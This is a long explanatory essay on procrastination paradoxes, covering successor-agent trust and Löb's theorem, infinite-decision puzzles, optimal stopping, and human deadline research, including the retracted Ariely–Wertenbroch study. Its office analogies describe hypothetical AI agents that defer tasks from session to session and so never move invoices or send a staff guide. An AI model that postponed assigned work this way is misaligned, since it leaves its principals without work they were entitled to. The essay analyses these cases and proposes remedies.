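*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* uses a broader definition that also covers programs that may never finish, which makes the gap easier to see. Suppose a program checks the agents one by one and outputs 1 when it finds one that presses. If none does, the program runs forever and outputs nothing. The definition then lets the oracle treat the probability of a 1 as any number from 0 to 1, including certainty.

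### Does the paradox matter?

The agent's argument is an induction without a base case. It shows that each step is fine if the next one is, but not that any agent definitely presses the button. The button will be pressed if each agent is lower than the one before in some order that can't descend forever, as in the countdown from *T*₇. But within a theory that includes the trust axiom, the agent's proof is valid even without such an order, so its verifier accepts it. A designer therefore has to leave out the axiom or weaken it, and either choice limits which successors the agent can approve.

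The paradox also depends on an infinite future, which no real agent has. If the agent knows which step is the last, it can wait until then and press the button, and its reasoning up to that point is sound. This is a good reason not to expect the paradox to occur literally in any machine. One reply is that people see at once that the agent has to press the button at some step, even if the steps never end, so a theory of reasoning that doesn't capture this is incomplete. A more practical reply is that the Löbian obstacle doesn't depend on infinity. It stops an agent that uses ZFC from approving its first rewrite, and Weaver's machine runs into it with only one assistant and one proof.

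A third way to avoid the paradox is to require utility to be continuous, which means that events far enough in the future can make only a small difference to it. The goal of pressing the button at some point does not meet this requirement. A history in which the agent first presses at step one billion is worth 1 and a history in which it never presses is worth 0, even though the two are identical before that step.

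Discounting makes the goal continuous, and this does remove the paradox. Let *v*ᵢ be the value that agent *i* expects if it waits, with 1 as the most it can be. Without discounting, if every agent waits, the values only have to satisfy *v*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ₊₁, so they can all be 1. With a discount factor of γ, they have to satisfy

*v*ᵢ = γ*v*ᵢ₊₁ = γ²*v*ᵢ₊₂ = … = γ^*k* *v*ᵢ₊ₖ ≤ γ^*k*

for every *k*. The right-hand side shrinks towards 0 as *k* grows, so *v*ᵢ must be 0. An agent can no longer expect a reward that none of its successors will earn, and it presses the button.

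However, discounting removes the paradox only by changing the goal, and this change does not suit every goal. A person who wants humanity to survive may think that extinction would matter greatly however late it happened.

Other critics doubt that proofs are the right model. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent's proofs about its surroundings depend on assumed probabilities, such as the chance that its memory is intact, and are therefore no more reliable than statistical estimates. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein and Soares worked, concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. It defends proofs as the best formal model then available of how an agent could reason about a successor too intelligent to predict in detail. The oracle version suggests that the paradox itself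 doesn't depend on proofs.

### Leaving work to the next session

An office agent offers a finite analogy. Suppose the harness ends the agent's session every evening and starts a new one each morning with the same instructions and a list of unfinished tasks. Tonight's session leaves the invoices where they are, on the grounds that tomorrow's session will either move them or have a good reason not to. This is only an analogy, because a language model that reasons this way isn't proving theorems and its sessions will come to an end, so neither Löb's theorem nor the procrastination theorem predicts what it will do.

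The circular support can still occur. If tomorrow's session will have the same instructions, list and free time as tonight's, tonight's decision is good evidence of what tomorrow's will be. A session that waits because the import tool will be repaired on Thursday is different, because its reason for expecting a later session to act doesn't depend on that session's reasons for waiting.

A finite future helps only if, in some session, the agent knows that the session is its last, or at least that it must act then. If the firm might cancel the agent without notice, the final session will look like all the others, and the agent can again leave the invoices for tomorrow. But even a small risk of cancellation gives the agent a reason to act now, just as the risk of an archive failing does.

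Agents can also delay in a finite world without making a mistake. In *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith study games in which several agents must complete a shared task by doing a set number of units of work within a fixed number of steps. Each agent wants the task done but would rather contribute less, and Schiavone and colleagues find that a rational agent tends to delay its work. Those agents have a reason to wait, because they would rather do less and others may do the work, whereas the agent with the button waits only because it trusts its later self.

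## When waiting always looks better than acting

The agent with the button gains nothing by waiting. In a related group of puzzles, each delay brings a real gain, so an agent that always takes the better option can keep waiting and end up with nothing.

The philosopher John Pollock described the simplest case in 1983, and Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reproduces it. A bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever. When should its owner drink it? Suppose that the owner lives forever, the bottle can't break, and drinking the wine on day *n* is worth *n*. Whichever day she picks, the next day would have been better, but never drinking it is worth 0.

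In some versions, waiting is also unpleasant. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes one called "Trumped". Donald Trump arrives in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. The next evening God offers two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, and he repeats the offer every evening after that. If Donald stops after *n* days in Hell, he collects 2*n* days in Heaven and comes out *n* days ahead. But he accepts every time, so he spends eternity in Hell.

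Landesman's *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?* (1995) gives a more realistic case. A charitable trust earns interest, so it can help more people the longer it holds its money. At 5% a year, £1 million grows to about £131.5 million after 100 years and £138.1 million after 101.

*The philanthropist's paradox*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical donor who tells trustees to keep investing until the money will do as much good as possible. The trustees never spend it, because whatever date they choose, they could help more people by choosing a later one.

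An office manager might ask an AI agent to write a guide to the new archive and send it to the staff "when it's as good as you can make it". If the agent can improve the guide a little every day, it will never send it.

The reasoning is the same in each case:

1. At every step, acting at the next step is worth more than acting now.
2. A rational agent takes the better option.
3. The agent therefore waits at every step.
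4. The steps never run out, so the agent never acts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* explains that the wine owner's preferences are consistent, while those of Quinn's self-torturer form a loop. She prefers drinking the wine later to drinking it earlier, and drinking it on any day to never drinking it. The plans "drink on day 1", "drink on day 2" and so on get steadily better, but the plan they approach, never drinking, is the worst. Philosophers call this a discontinuity at infinity.

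Arntzenius and colleagues give another example, in which a bank repeatedly offers Donald ten numbered roubles on the condition that he burns the lowest-numbered one he holds. It makes infinitely many offers between noon and one o'clock, at ever shorter intervals. Donald gains nine roubles each time, yet at one o'clock he has none, because he burned rouble 1 at the first offer, rouble 2 at the second, and so on for every rouble. In *An Infinite Decision Puzzle*, Barrett and Arntzenius describe an agent that takes the greatest possible profit on every transaction and ends up worse off than one that takes the least.

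Waiting is worth *n* + 1 only if the agent acts at the next step, and the argument for waiting depends on the unstated assumption that it will. Arntzenius and colleagues similarly criticize Donald for never considering which later offers he will accept. An owner who knows she will never drink the wine later should drink it today, but she still has to decide what to do later.

### Committing to a date

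She could commit in advance to a particular day. Arntzenius and colleagues examine commitment through a puzzle about Eve, who wants above all to stay in the Garden of Eden and, after that, to eat as much apple as possible. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve can take any finite number without penalty, but she loses the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever she does with the other pieces, taking piece 1 gets her more apple and makes no difference to whether she stays. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all and loses the Garden.

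If Eve can bind herself, she can commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. A plan she is free to revise doesn't help, because after a million pieces, taking one more still looks better than stopping. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if her present choice can't influence her later ones, rationality requires her to take every piece. Such agents suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with an endless line of advisors in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Advisor 37 can't affect what the others decide, so the best advice is to take piece 37.

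One objection is that if the advisors think alike, a refusal by advisor 37 is evidence that the others will refuse too. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this reasoning because they hold that only the effects of a choice count. The reasoning has some appeal for an AI agent whose daily sessions run the same model with the same instructions. But if such an agent had the wine and assumed that every later session would choose as it does, it would conclude that waiting once means waiting forever, so it would drink on day 1 and get a value of 1 when it could have had 1,000.

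For an AI agent, a binding commitment usually has to come from the harness. A note in the agent's memory to send the guide on 1 June is only a plan, which the agent can revise on 31 May. The commitment is binding if the harness sends the latest draft on 1 June whatever the model decides.

*The philanthropist's paradox* shows that setting a date to reconsider is not enough to ensure action. It describes a donor who cares only about people alive at the time of the decision. In 2017 he invests his money for fifty years because it will double and many of those people will still be alive. In 2067 the same reasoning, applied to the people alive then, favours waiting another fifty years. He could legally bind himself in 2017 to spend the money in 2067, but in 2067 he would regret having done so.

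Committing to a day ensures that the agent drinks the wine, but the agent still has to decide which day. If the value of waiting approaches a ceiling, Arntzenius and colleagues suggest choosing a large number, which comes close to the ceiling. If there is no ceiling, they only rank the options. For example, if God lets someone choose any finite lifespan, asking for two years is better than asking for one, and asking for three is better still.

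### Settling for good enough

Satisficing means taking an option that is good enough while knowing that a better one is available. The owner could decide that a value of 1,000 is enough and drink the wine on day 1,000.

However, satisficing also permits an agent to wait. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) discusses an agent that can produce *n* units of value at time *n* or postpone. If producing *n* units is good enough, postponing is good enough too, because more will be available next time. A satisficer can therefore postpone forever without making a choice that the theory forbids.

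The encyclopedia's solution is to judge whole strategies instead of single choices. "Drink on day 1,000" and "drink on day 5,000" are both good enough, but "never drink" is not. This resembles Tenenbaum and Raffman's view that an agent can go wrong over a period without going wrong on any one day. But on day 5,000, the owner can switch to "drink on day 6,000", which is also good enough. She has to keep to one strategy if she is ever to drink the wine, so satisficing still depends on commitment.

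Philosophers also disagree about whether settling is rational when no best option exists. Tucker's *How to Think About Satisficing* describes a genie who offers any level of well-being a person names. Roy Sorensen argues that every choice is irrational because a better one is always available. Pollock, David Schmidtz and Michael Slote think a person can rationally name some very high level. Their view is more useful for making decisions, since a person who asks the genie for great happiness chooses better than one who asks for none.

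Tucker distinguishes people who want only a certain amount from people who want as much as possible and settle because there is no maximum. This distinction affects where a threshold comes from. If the manager wants a guide that answers the staff's ten most common questions, that aim sets the threshold, so it isn't arbitrary. If the manager wants the best possible guide, the agent has to invent a threshold.

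Pollock later extended the problem to planning by autonomous agents. In *Against Optimality*, Pollock argues that outside artificially limited problems there is usually no best plan, because an agent can nearly always improve a plan by adding steps towards another goal. An office robot might prefer delivering a document to one office rather than another, but the second plan becomes better if the robot adds recharging its battery. Pollock concludes that an agent should adopt a plan if it improves on the plans the agent already has.

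In the wine example, an agent following this rule would adopt a plan to drink on day 1,000, which is better than having no plan. But it would then replace that plan with one for day 1,001, and so on, so it would also need a limit on how often it revises its plans.

### Why no owner can get every day right

Suppose the owner knows what she would do on every later day if she still had the wine. On any given day, she should wait if she would drink it later, and drink it now if she would not. She can't follow this rule on every day:

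1. Suppose she would drink on some day, such as day 50. By the rule, she would not drink on any day after that.
2. On day 51, she would therefore have no later day on which she would drink, so the rule tells her to drink on day 51. This contradicts the first line.
3. So there is no day on which she would drink.
4. In that case, the rule tells her to drink on day 1, which is another contradiction.

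This has the same structure as Yablo's paradox, an endless list of copies of the sentence "every later sentence on this list is false". *A paradox for supertask decision makers* (Bacon, 2011) uses a similar rule in a puzzle about an infinite series of decisions. An agent can respond rationally to any single decision in the series, but not to all of them.

Arntzenius and colleagues reject separate standards for a whole series of choices, arguing that people only ever face individual decisions. In their view, an agent who makes every choice rationally can't be faulted. Bacon's result limits how much this view helps, because in some series no agent can make every choice rationally. In those series, it is unreasonable to demand that an agent do so, and the agent can't use that demand to justify waiting forever.

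The owner can still avoid a mistake in every choice she actually faces. Suppose she drinks on day 50 because she correctly predicts that she would otherwise wait forever. She is right to drink then, and she was right to wait on the first 49 days because she was going to drink on day 50. The only wrong choices are the ones she would have made later, which she never faces. An agent that expects to keep postponing a task therefore has a good reason to do it now. But the same reasoning would have worked on day 5 or day 500, so the day is still arbitrary.

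### Stopping at random

The owner could decide at random, drinking each day with probability *p*. The chance that she never drinks is then zero, and on average she drinks on day 1/*p*. If *p* is one in a thousand, the expected value is 1,000. Halving *p* doubles the expected value, so the choice of *p* is as arbitrary as the choice of a date.

Some random rules have an infinite expected value. For example, she could drink on day 2 with probability 1/2, on day 4 with probability 1/4, on day 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible days adds 1 to the expected value. Even so, she drinks on day 2 half the time, and waiting one day past whatever date she draws would always give her better wine.

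Random stopping also requires that she be unable to ignore the result of the draw, because even when the result is to drink today, waiting until tomorrow is still better.

Accidents can have the same effect. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with pointing out that Eve's commitment has to be extremely robust. If she has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each piece by accident, she is certain to take infinitely many. The same weakness would help the wine owner. If she meant to wait forever but had that chance each day of drinking the wine by accident, she would eventually drink it, after ten million days on average.

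### When there is a best time to act

Once waiting carries a risk, it may be possible to work out exactly when to act. *Optimal Stopping and Applications* defines optimal stopping as the study of when to take a given action to maximise an expected payoff or minimise an expected cost.

Suppose acting at step *t* pays *t*, and each step carries a 1% chance of losing everything. A plan to act at step *t* is worth *t* × 0.99^*t*. Waiting one more step multiplies this value by

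0.99 × (*t* + 1) / *t*

This is greater than 1 before step 99, exactly 1 at step 99, and less than 1 afterwards. Steps 99 and 100 are therefore equally good, and both are better than any other.

| Planned step | Chance of getting there | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9.0 |
| 50 | 61% | 30.3 |
| 99 or 100 | 37% | 36.6 |
| 200 | 13% | 26.8 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 3.3 |

A rough estimate of the risk is enough for the agent. Acting at any step from 75 to 130 gives at least 96% of the best expected payoff. An agent that thought the risk was 2% would act at step 49 or 50 and still get more than four-fifths of the best expected payoff. If it thought the risk was 0.5%, it would act at step 199 or 200 and get nearly three-quarters.

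The agent can also find the answer by comparing acting now with waiting one more step. At step 99, acting is worth 99, and waiting one more step is worth 0.99 × 100, also 99. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* describes when this comparison is enough. A problem is monotone if, once stopping is at least as good as continuing for one more step, it stays that way. If a monotone problem has a fixed end, the agent should stop as soon as stopping is at least as good. Problems without an end need further conditions to ensure that versions with later and later ends approximate the endless one.

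There may be no best time to stop, even when waiting is risky. Suppose a prize starts at 1, and each flip of a fair coin either triples it or reduces it to zero. The player may stop before any flip. A plan to flip *n* times has an expected value of (3/2)^*n*, so planning one more flip always raises the expected value by half. Ten flips have an expected value of about 58, with roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning anything. Twenty flips have an expected value of about 3,325, with about a one-in-a-million chance. No number of flips is best, and a player who never stops loses everything with probability 1.

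The two games differ in how fast the payoff grows. In the first, waiting doubles the payoff at step 1 but adds only about 1% at step 99, so a constant risk eventually outweighs the gain. In the second, each successful flip triples the prize, no matter how many came before. Discounting creates a best time to stop only if the discount factor is below 2/3 per flip, far lower than designers normally use.

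Landesman's trust is more like the coin game. With 5% interest and a 1% annual risk of losing the whole fund, each year of waiting raises the expected gift by about 4%. Waiting would lower the expected gift only if the annual risk exceeded about 4.8%.

### When someone has to choose a limit

A real agent has a solvable problem if, from some point on, waiting is always expected to do more harm than good. This is probably true of the archive guide. The agent will run out of important improvements, while staff who don't have the guide keep losing time. The agent should send it once another day's work would help them less than the delay would hurt them.

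*The philanthropist's paradox* suggests that the trustees could spend the money once they have enough to solve all the world's problems, though this fails if the cost of solving them grows faster than the fund. The end of the universe would also set a real deadline.

A limit on how much the principal can use has the same effect. If a prize above 1,000 is worth only 1,000 to the principal, the coin player should stop after six flips. The expected value of that plan is about 11.4, compared with 7.8 for seven flips.

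However, the solution to a stopping problem may not be what the principal wants. If the coin game allows at most twenty flips, a player who maximises the expected prize will take all twenty and almost certainly win nothing. A manager would not want an agent to risk the firm's savings this way, even to maximise the average return. The agent has to know how much risk its principal will accept before it can calculate when to stop.

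Someone has to set a limit when the gains from waiting keep exceeding the risks, or when the agent can't estimate either. The principal is usually the best person to set it, because the principal bears the consequences of waiting and of stopping too soon. If a manager asks an agent to write a staff guide and doesn't set a limit, the agent can propose a date and ask the harness to enforce it. The choice between the thirtieth draft and the thirty-first may be arbitrary, but the staff can use either one, and without a limit the agent may never send the guide.

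## What human research shows about procrastination and deadlines

People also put off jobs that they intend to do, often when they gain nothing by waiting. Economists and psychologists have proposed several explanations and tested whether deadlines help. Which explanation is correct matters for AI agents, because a remedy that works by countering a human motive may not help an agent that lacks that motive.

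### Present bias

The best-known explanation of procrastination in economics is present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, illustrate it with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February, almost everyone would choose the seven hours, but when 1 April comes, most people would rather put the work off.

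In their model, a person on day *t* values what happens from then on as

*u*ₜ + β(δ*u*ₜ₊₁ + δ²*u*ₜ₊₂ + δ³*u*ₜ₊₃ + …)

where *u* is how good or bad each day is. The number δ is a constant discount factor, which never causes such reversals on its own. The number β is the same for every later day, however distant, and a person with β below 1 has a present bias.

Suppose a clerk has to move the invoices by hand. The work takes 10 units of effort whichever day she does it, and each day she delays takes 1 more, because she has to search two archives. Let β be 0.8 and δ be 1.

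| When she does the job | Total cost | How the cost looks to her today |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 10 |
| Tomorrow | 11 | 8.8 |
| In two days | 12 | 9.6 |
| In three days | 13 | 10.4 |

If the clerk expects to do the job tomorrow, waiting looks better than starting. The next morning the same table applies, so she waits again, and she never moves the invoices. After ten days, she has put as much effort into searching as the job would have taken. O'Donoghue and Rabin call such a person naive because she believes her bias will be gone tomorrow.

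A sophisticated person has the same bias but predicts her own behaviour correctly. She will accept a delay of two days but not three. Suppose she knows that she will move the invoices on Thursday if she hasn't done it by then. On Tuesday, waiting until Thursday looks like 9.6, and on Wednesday it looks like 8.8, so she waits on both days. On Thursday, she knows that if she waits again she won't act until Sunday, which looks like 10.4, so she moves the invoices that day, at most two days late.

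Knowing about the bias may not be enough to prevent procrastination if people underestimate it. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, extended the model to such people. Suppose the clerk thinks her β will be 0.9 from tomorrow. She then expects her later self to accept a delay of one day but not two, since 0.9 × 12 is 10.8. If she waits today, she expects the job to be done within two days, which is a delay she can accept. She reasons this way every day and never starts. In this example, any estimate above about 0.83 has the same result. O'Donoghue and Rabin proved that however slightly a person underestimates the bias, there is some task that the person would put off forever.

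They also found that offering someone a better option can stop them from doing anything. Suppose the clerk could do a rough sort that takes 3 units of effort and saves her 1 a day. Waiting until tomorrow feels like 0.8 × (3 + 1), or 3.2 units, which is more than 3, so she does it at once. Now suppose she could also do a full reorganisation that takes 10 units and saves her 2 a day. Over a few years this is much better than the rough sort, so she plans to do it instead. But waiting a day feels like 0.8 × (10 + 2), or 9.6 units, which is less than 10, so she puts it off every day and doesn't do the rough sort either. Similarly, people can procrastinate more over important goals than over trivial ones, because they make more ambitious plans for important goals, and those plans take more effort to begin.

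A firm deadline should help a naive person, because if the manager won't accept the work after Friday, the clerk can't tell herself on Friday that she will do it tomorrow. But she may still do the work at the worst possible time. In an example from *Doing It Now or Later*, a moviegoer must give up one of the next four Saturdays to write a report, and the films on those days are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. If her β is one half and she is naive, she puts the report off three times and misses the best film. If she is sophisticated, with the same β, she writes it on the second Saturday and misses the film worth 5. Without present bias, she would have written it on the first.

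Foresight can also make things worse when the pleasant part comes first. Suppose the same person has one free ticket to use over the four weeks. The naive version waits until the third film. The sophisticated version predicts that she would give in on the third Saturday, and that knowing this would make her give in on the second, so she uses the ticket on the first film, which is the worst.

### Forgetting, waiting for a good day, and saving effort

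People may also fail to do a task because they forget it. *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion* (Knowles, Servátka and colleagues, 2021) describes two models of forgetting. In Taubinsky's model (2014), a person has some chance of remembering the task each day, and that chance falls over time but never reaches zero. If it levels off at 2% a day, she has about a 45% chance of remembering at least once in the next thirty days, and a 99.9% chance within a year. In Ericson's model (2017), a person who forgets a task never remembers it.

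In both models, a long deadline can be harmful because people put the task off while they still remember it. With no deadline, everyone who means to do the task eventually does it under Taubinsky's assumptions, but in Ericson's model the unlimited time doesn't help someone who has already forgotten.

Taubinsky's experiment suggests that forgetting is a large part of the problem. Knowles and colleagues report that participants had either two days or 21 days to complete a survey, and that the shorter deadline raised completion from 42% to 59%. Reminders raised completion by 31 percentage points under the long deadline and 15 under the short one, which narrowed the gap between the two by 16 points.

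Delay can also be sensible. Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, point out that a task is more of a burden on some days than on others, so it can make sense to wait for a quiet afternoon. The best policy is then to do the task on the first day when the burden falls below some threshold. A person with present bias uses a lower threshold and so tends to act later. Since people with and without present bias both wait, a late finish alone doesn't show whether someone has it.

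*A normative account of procrastination and its correlates, consequences, and interventions* predicts that how much people procrastinate depends on how steeply they discount later rewards, how large the reward is, how unpleasant the task is and what else they could be doing. On this account, the best schedule also depends on how effort increases with time spent working. If four hours of proofreading in one day is more than twice as tiring as two, it makes sense to spread the work out. If most of the effort lies in getting started, it makes sense to do everything in one sitting, perhaps near the end, and the delay is not procrastination because it is the best use of the person's effort.

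### The retracted study of 2002

For more than twenty years, the best-known evidence that deadlines help came from Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, deadlines, and performance* (2002). In the first of its two main studies, 99 professionals on an executive course at MIT wrote three short papers. One class had evenly spaced deadlines, while students in the other chose their own. The class with evenly spaced deadlines got higher final grades.

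In the second study, 60 participants had three weeks to proofread three texts, each containing 100 errors. They earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost a dollar for each day a text was late. Ariely and Wertenbroch reported that participants with weekly deadlines corrected 136.1 errors on average, compared with 71.1 for those with only a final deadline. Participants who set their own deadlines came in between.

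Neither result can now serve as evidence. Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the proofreading study with 124 participants in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, published in final form in *Psychological Science* in July 2026. They doubled the payments and penalties, moved the work online and wrote new materials because Ariely had told them he no longer had the instructions. The type of deadline made no detectable difference to errors found, days late or earnings. The *F* statistics were 0.18, 0.35 and 0.22, respectively. They should be around 1 if the type of deadline has no effect, and a significant result would have required a value above 3.

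Many participants also dropped out, whereas the 2002 paper implied that everyone had finished. Even the group with weekly deadlines, which did best, handed in only 52% of the texts. The rest of the data looked sensible. Participants who spent longer on a text found more errors, and those who did well on one text did well on the others.

The replication can't rule out a modest benefit. Hyndman and Bisin based their sample size on the very large effect in the original study. With about 40 people in each group, a comparison of two groups has only about a 60% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

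Doubts about the original data came from the blog Data Colada, where three behavioural scientists examine published research. Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, analysed files that, by their account, Hyndman had received from Ariely's MIT email address in 2006. The files reproduce every average in the published figure for the proofreading study. Simonsohn and colleagues reported four anomalies:

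- The difference between weekly deadlines and a single final one was 2.5 standard deviations. The difference in height between men and women is about 1.8.
- In the group with only a final deadline, 18 of the 20 participants had a "twin" who had found exactly the same number of errors in each of the three texts.
- How well participants did on one text barely predicted how well they did on another. The correlations were between 0.03 and 0.27, compared with 0.74 to 0.90 in the replication.
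- When asked how many minutes they had spent, only 11.7% gave a round number. In the replication, 85% did.

Simonsohn and colleagues concluded that someone had "severely tampered with or fabricated" the data. In a second post, *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, they examined the executive course. In the class with evenly spaced deadlines, every final grade could be calculated from a simple average of the student's marks. In the other class, the same rule worked for 36 of 49 students, and the other 13 grades were off by whole numbers. Twelve of those 13 differences favoured the claim that students who spread out their deadlines did better. When Simonsohn and colleagues undid the changes, they obtained the statistical result printed in a 2001 draft. They inferred that someone had altered the grades after the paper was first submitted to the journal, but they did not say who in either post.

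They calculated that the altered grades did not change the class average, so the alterations don't explain why the class with fixed deadlines did better overall. That comparison was already weak, because Bisin and Hyndman had found in the same data that the difference was not significant for the three papers to which the deadlines applied.

Wertenbroch called the evidence of tampering convincing and wrote that "much or all of the data" were false. Both he and Simonsohn and colleagues say that he never had the data for the published studies. Ariely (2026), in *An Update*, acknowledged "serious anomalies" and wrote that he could not answer the questions about them from his records or memory. According to the published replication, he had earlier argued that the files might not be the actual data. In a later video, which Retraction Watch quotes in *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely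 retracted* (2026), he said that the data could not be trusted and that he was not sure how this had happened.

In July, Wertenbroch asked the journal to retract the paper, and it did so on 2 September 2026. The paper's claims about performance are therefore not evidence for or against deadlines. Wertenbroch distinguishes these claims from the claim that people want deadlines, which has independent support.

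### People ask for deadlines that may not help them

In the replication, about nine in ten of the participants who could set their own deadlines did so, even though missing one would cost them money. On average, they set the deadline for the first text more than eleven days earlier than they had to.

In theory, asking for a binding deadline is a sign of self-knowledge. Someone without present bias doesn't want one, because it only takes away chances to do the job on a better day. Someone who is fully naive about her present bias doesn't want one either, because she expects to act tomorrow anyway. So someone who asks for a deadline presumably suspects that she will put the work off, though she won't necessarily choose a good deadline.

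Bisin and Hyndman tested this with students at New York University. The task was to alphabetize a list of 150 or 200 words, which usually took less than an hour. Some students had one week to do a single list for $20. Others had two weeks to do up to three lists for $15 each. Students could not submit a list after its deadline, and the software rejected any list with a mistake.

About 31% of students with a single list set themselves an earlier deadline when given the option. Among students with three lists, between a third and 62% set one for the first list, depending on the session.

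| Deadlines before the final one | One list | Three lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.0% |
| Set by the experimenters | Not tested | 40.6% |
| Students could set their own | 57.1% | 36.8% |

With a single list, the difference could easily be due to chance. With three lists, students who could set their own deadlines did worst, and Bisin and Hyndman report a significant difference between them and students without deadlines. But the difference is only barely significant when each list counts as a separate observation, and students who gave up on one list usually gave up on the rest. The experiment is stronger evidence that deadlines didn't help than that they did harm.

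The timing suggests why the deadlines failed. Students given three lists and imposed deadlines completed a burst of lists just before each deadline. By each of the first two deadlines, they had completed at least as many lists as the group without deadlines, but that group could keep working and had overtaken them by the end. Students with deadlines often started late, made a mistake and had no time to correct it. Bisin and Hyndman conclude that a deadline commits people to act, but also removes later opportunities that might have suited them better and makes overconfidence more harmful.

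Bisin and Hyndman also used a survey to predict which students were present-biased. Those students were slower than others when they had one list, but not when they had three. Bisin and Hyndman suggest that repeated tasks prompt people to control themselves without outside help, in which case a deadline would make little difference.

Another experiment, published by Burger and colleagues in 2011, had a similar result. As Hyndman and Bisin describe it, the researchers offered people $95 to study for 75 hours in a particular place over five weeks. Some participants also had to log about twelve hours in each of the first four weeks. About 40% of those with weekly targets finished, compared with more than 60% of those without.

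In all these experiments, even the groups "without deadlines" had a final date, so the experiments tested the effect of adding interim deadlines. The results are relevant to a long project with a known end, but none of the experiments tested a task with no deadline at all.

### One week, one month or no deadline

In 2014, Knowles and colleagues wrote to 3,276 people chosen at random from the New Zealand electoral roll. They asked each person to complete a five-minute online survey and offered to give $10 to the person's choice of two charities in return. A third of the letters set a deadline of about a week, a third set one of about four weeks, and a third mentioned no deadline.

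| Deadline | Letters delivered | Responses | Response rate | Responses in the first three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1,063 | 70 | 6.59% | 34 |
| One month | 1,066 | 59 | 5.53% | 21 |
| None | 1,070 | 89 | 8.32% | 41 |

The letters with no deadline got the most responses, and those with a one-month deadline got the fewest. If the deadline made no difference, differences at least this large between the groups would occur about 4% of the time.

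When the groups in this ranking are compared two at a time, only the difference between no deadline and one month is clear (*p* of about 0.01). The differences between one week and one month (*p* of about 0.3) and between no deadline and one week (about 0.13) could easily be chance. Knowles and colleagues report all three differences as significant, but their regression treats each of three mailings as a cluster, and this method is unreliable with so few clusters.

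Only three people in the group with no deadline replied after more than a month, on days 38, 52 and 145, and almost half of that group's responses came within three days. This doesn't match Taubinsky's model, which the researchers had used to predict the ranking and in which people with no deadline eventually remember. The one-month group was slow from the start, had almost no responses between days 14 and 27, and then had a small burst at the end. After the third day, it had about as many responses as the one-week group (38 against 36), so it fell behind almost entirely in the first three days.

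Knowles and colleagues suggest that a one-month deadline seems to give people permission to procrastinate, because it implies that a reply in three weeks would be acceptable. A letter with no deadline doesn't imply that. This explanation fits the timing better than forgetting does, but the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

The contrary evidence comes from an experiment by Tversky and Shafir (1992), which Knowles and colleagues summarise. Tversky and Shafir offered students $5 to complete and return a long questionnaire. The return rate was 60% with a five-day deadline, 42% with a three-week deadline and 25% with no deadline.

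Several differences between the two experiments might explain this. Tversky and Shafir's students were earning money for themselves, whereas the New Zealanders were earning it for a charity. A letter on the kitchen table may have reminded the New Zealanders to reply, and Knowles and colleagues could not find out whether the students had a similar reminder. The response rate was also much lower in New Zealand, where more than nine in ten people never replied. Many of them probably never intended to, so the survey measures how many people took up a request more than how many carried out a plan. A manager's agent has already accepted the job, so it is more like a student who took the questionnaire home meaning to fill it in.

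There is more agreement that short deadlines work better than long ones, at least when people are doing something for themselves. Knowles and colleagues cite experiments by Shu and Gneezy, published in 2010, that gave people vouchers for a café or a cinema. People were more likely to use a café voucher that expired in three weeks than one that expired in two months, and more likely to use a cinema voucher that expired in two weeks than one that expired in six. People can put off even a pleasant outing, so a dislike of effort can't fully explain delay. The experiments had no group whose vouchers never expired.

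The length of the deadline has mattered less for gifts to charity. Damgaard and Gravert emailed past donors to a Danish charity that their gifts would be matched if they gave within three, ten or 34 days. The length of the deadline made no detectable difference, because people mostly gave promptly or not at all.

### Which mechanisms could affect an AI agent

A tired or bored clerk puts off processing invoices because the work is unpleasant, but there is no reason to assume that an AI agent finds it unpleasant. Explanations based on aversion, fatigue or the satisfaction of helping a charity can't be assumed to apply to an agent without evidence that it has something similar. The same is true of the theory, which Hyndman and Bisin mention, that people's motivation rises as a deadline approaches. An agent trained on human writing might imitate any of these patterns, but only tests on agents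 can show whether it does.

The arithmetic of present bias, on the other hand, applies whether or not an agent minds the work. Suppose a harness starts a new session every day and tells it to count today's results in full and all later results at 80%. Moving the invoices would take up time in which the session could earn 10 points by answering other requests, and each day of delay loses 1 point. The clerk's table then applies to every session. A designer can prevent this by using one constant discount factor, or by scoring the agent on the whole period instead of day by day.

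Naivety requires only a false prediction. An agent that writes "tomorrow's session will do it" is predicting the behaviour of a program much like itself, and it may be wrong for the same reason as the clerk. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that people who keep breaking their plans may eventually learn that the plans are worthless, but they doubt this happens quickly. An agent could learn it within a morning if its notes record how many times it has deferred the task.

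The problem of the better option also applies to AI agents. An agent that could make a simple index of the invoices today may leave it because it plans a complete reorganisation, then keep putting that off because each day's requests look more pressing. Splitting the work so that the agent can finish the index first and still do the reorganisation later would avoid this.

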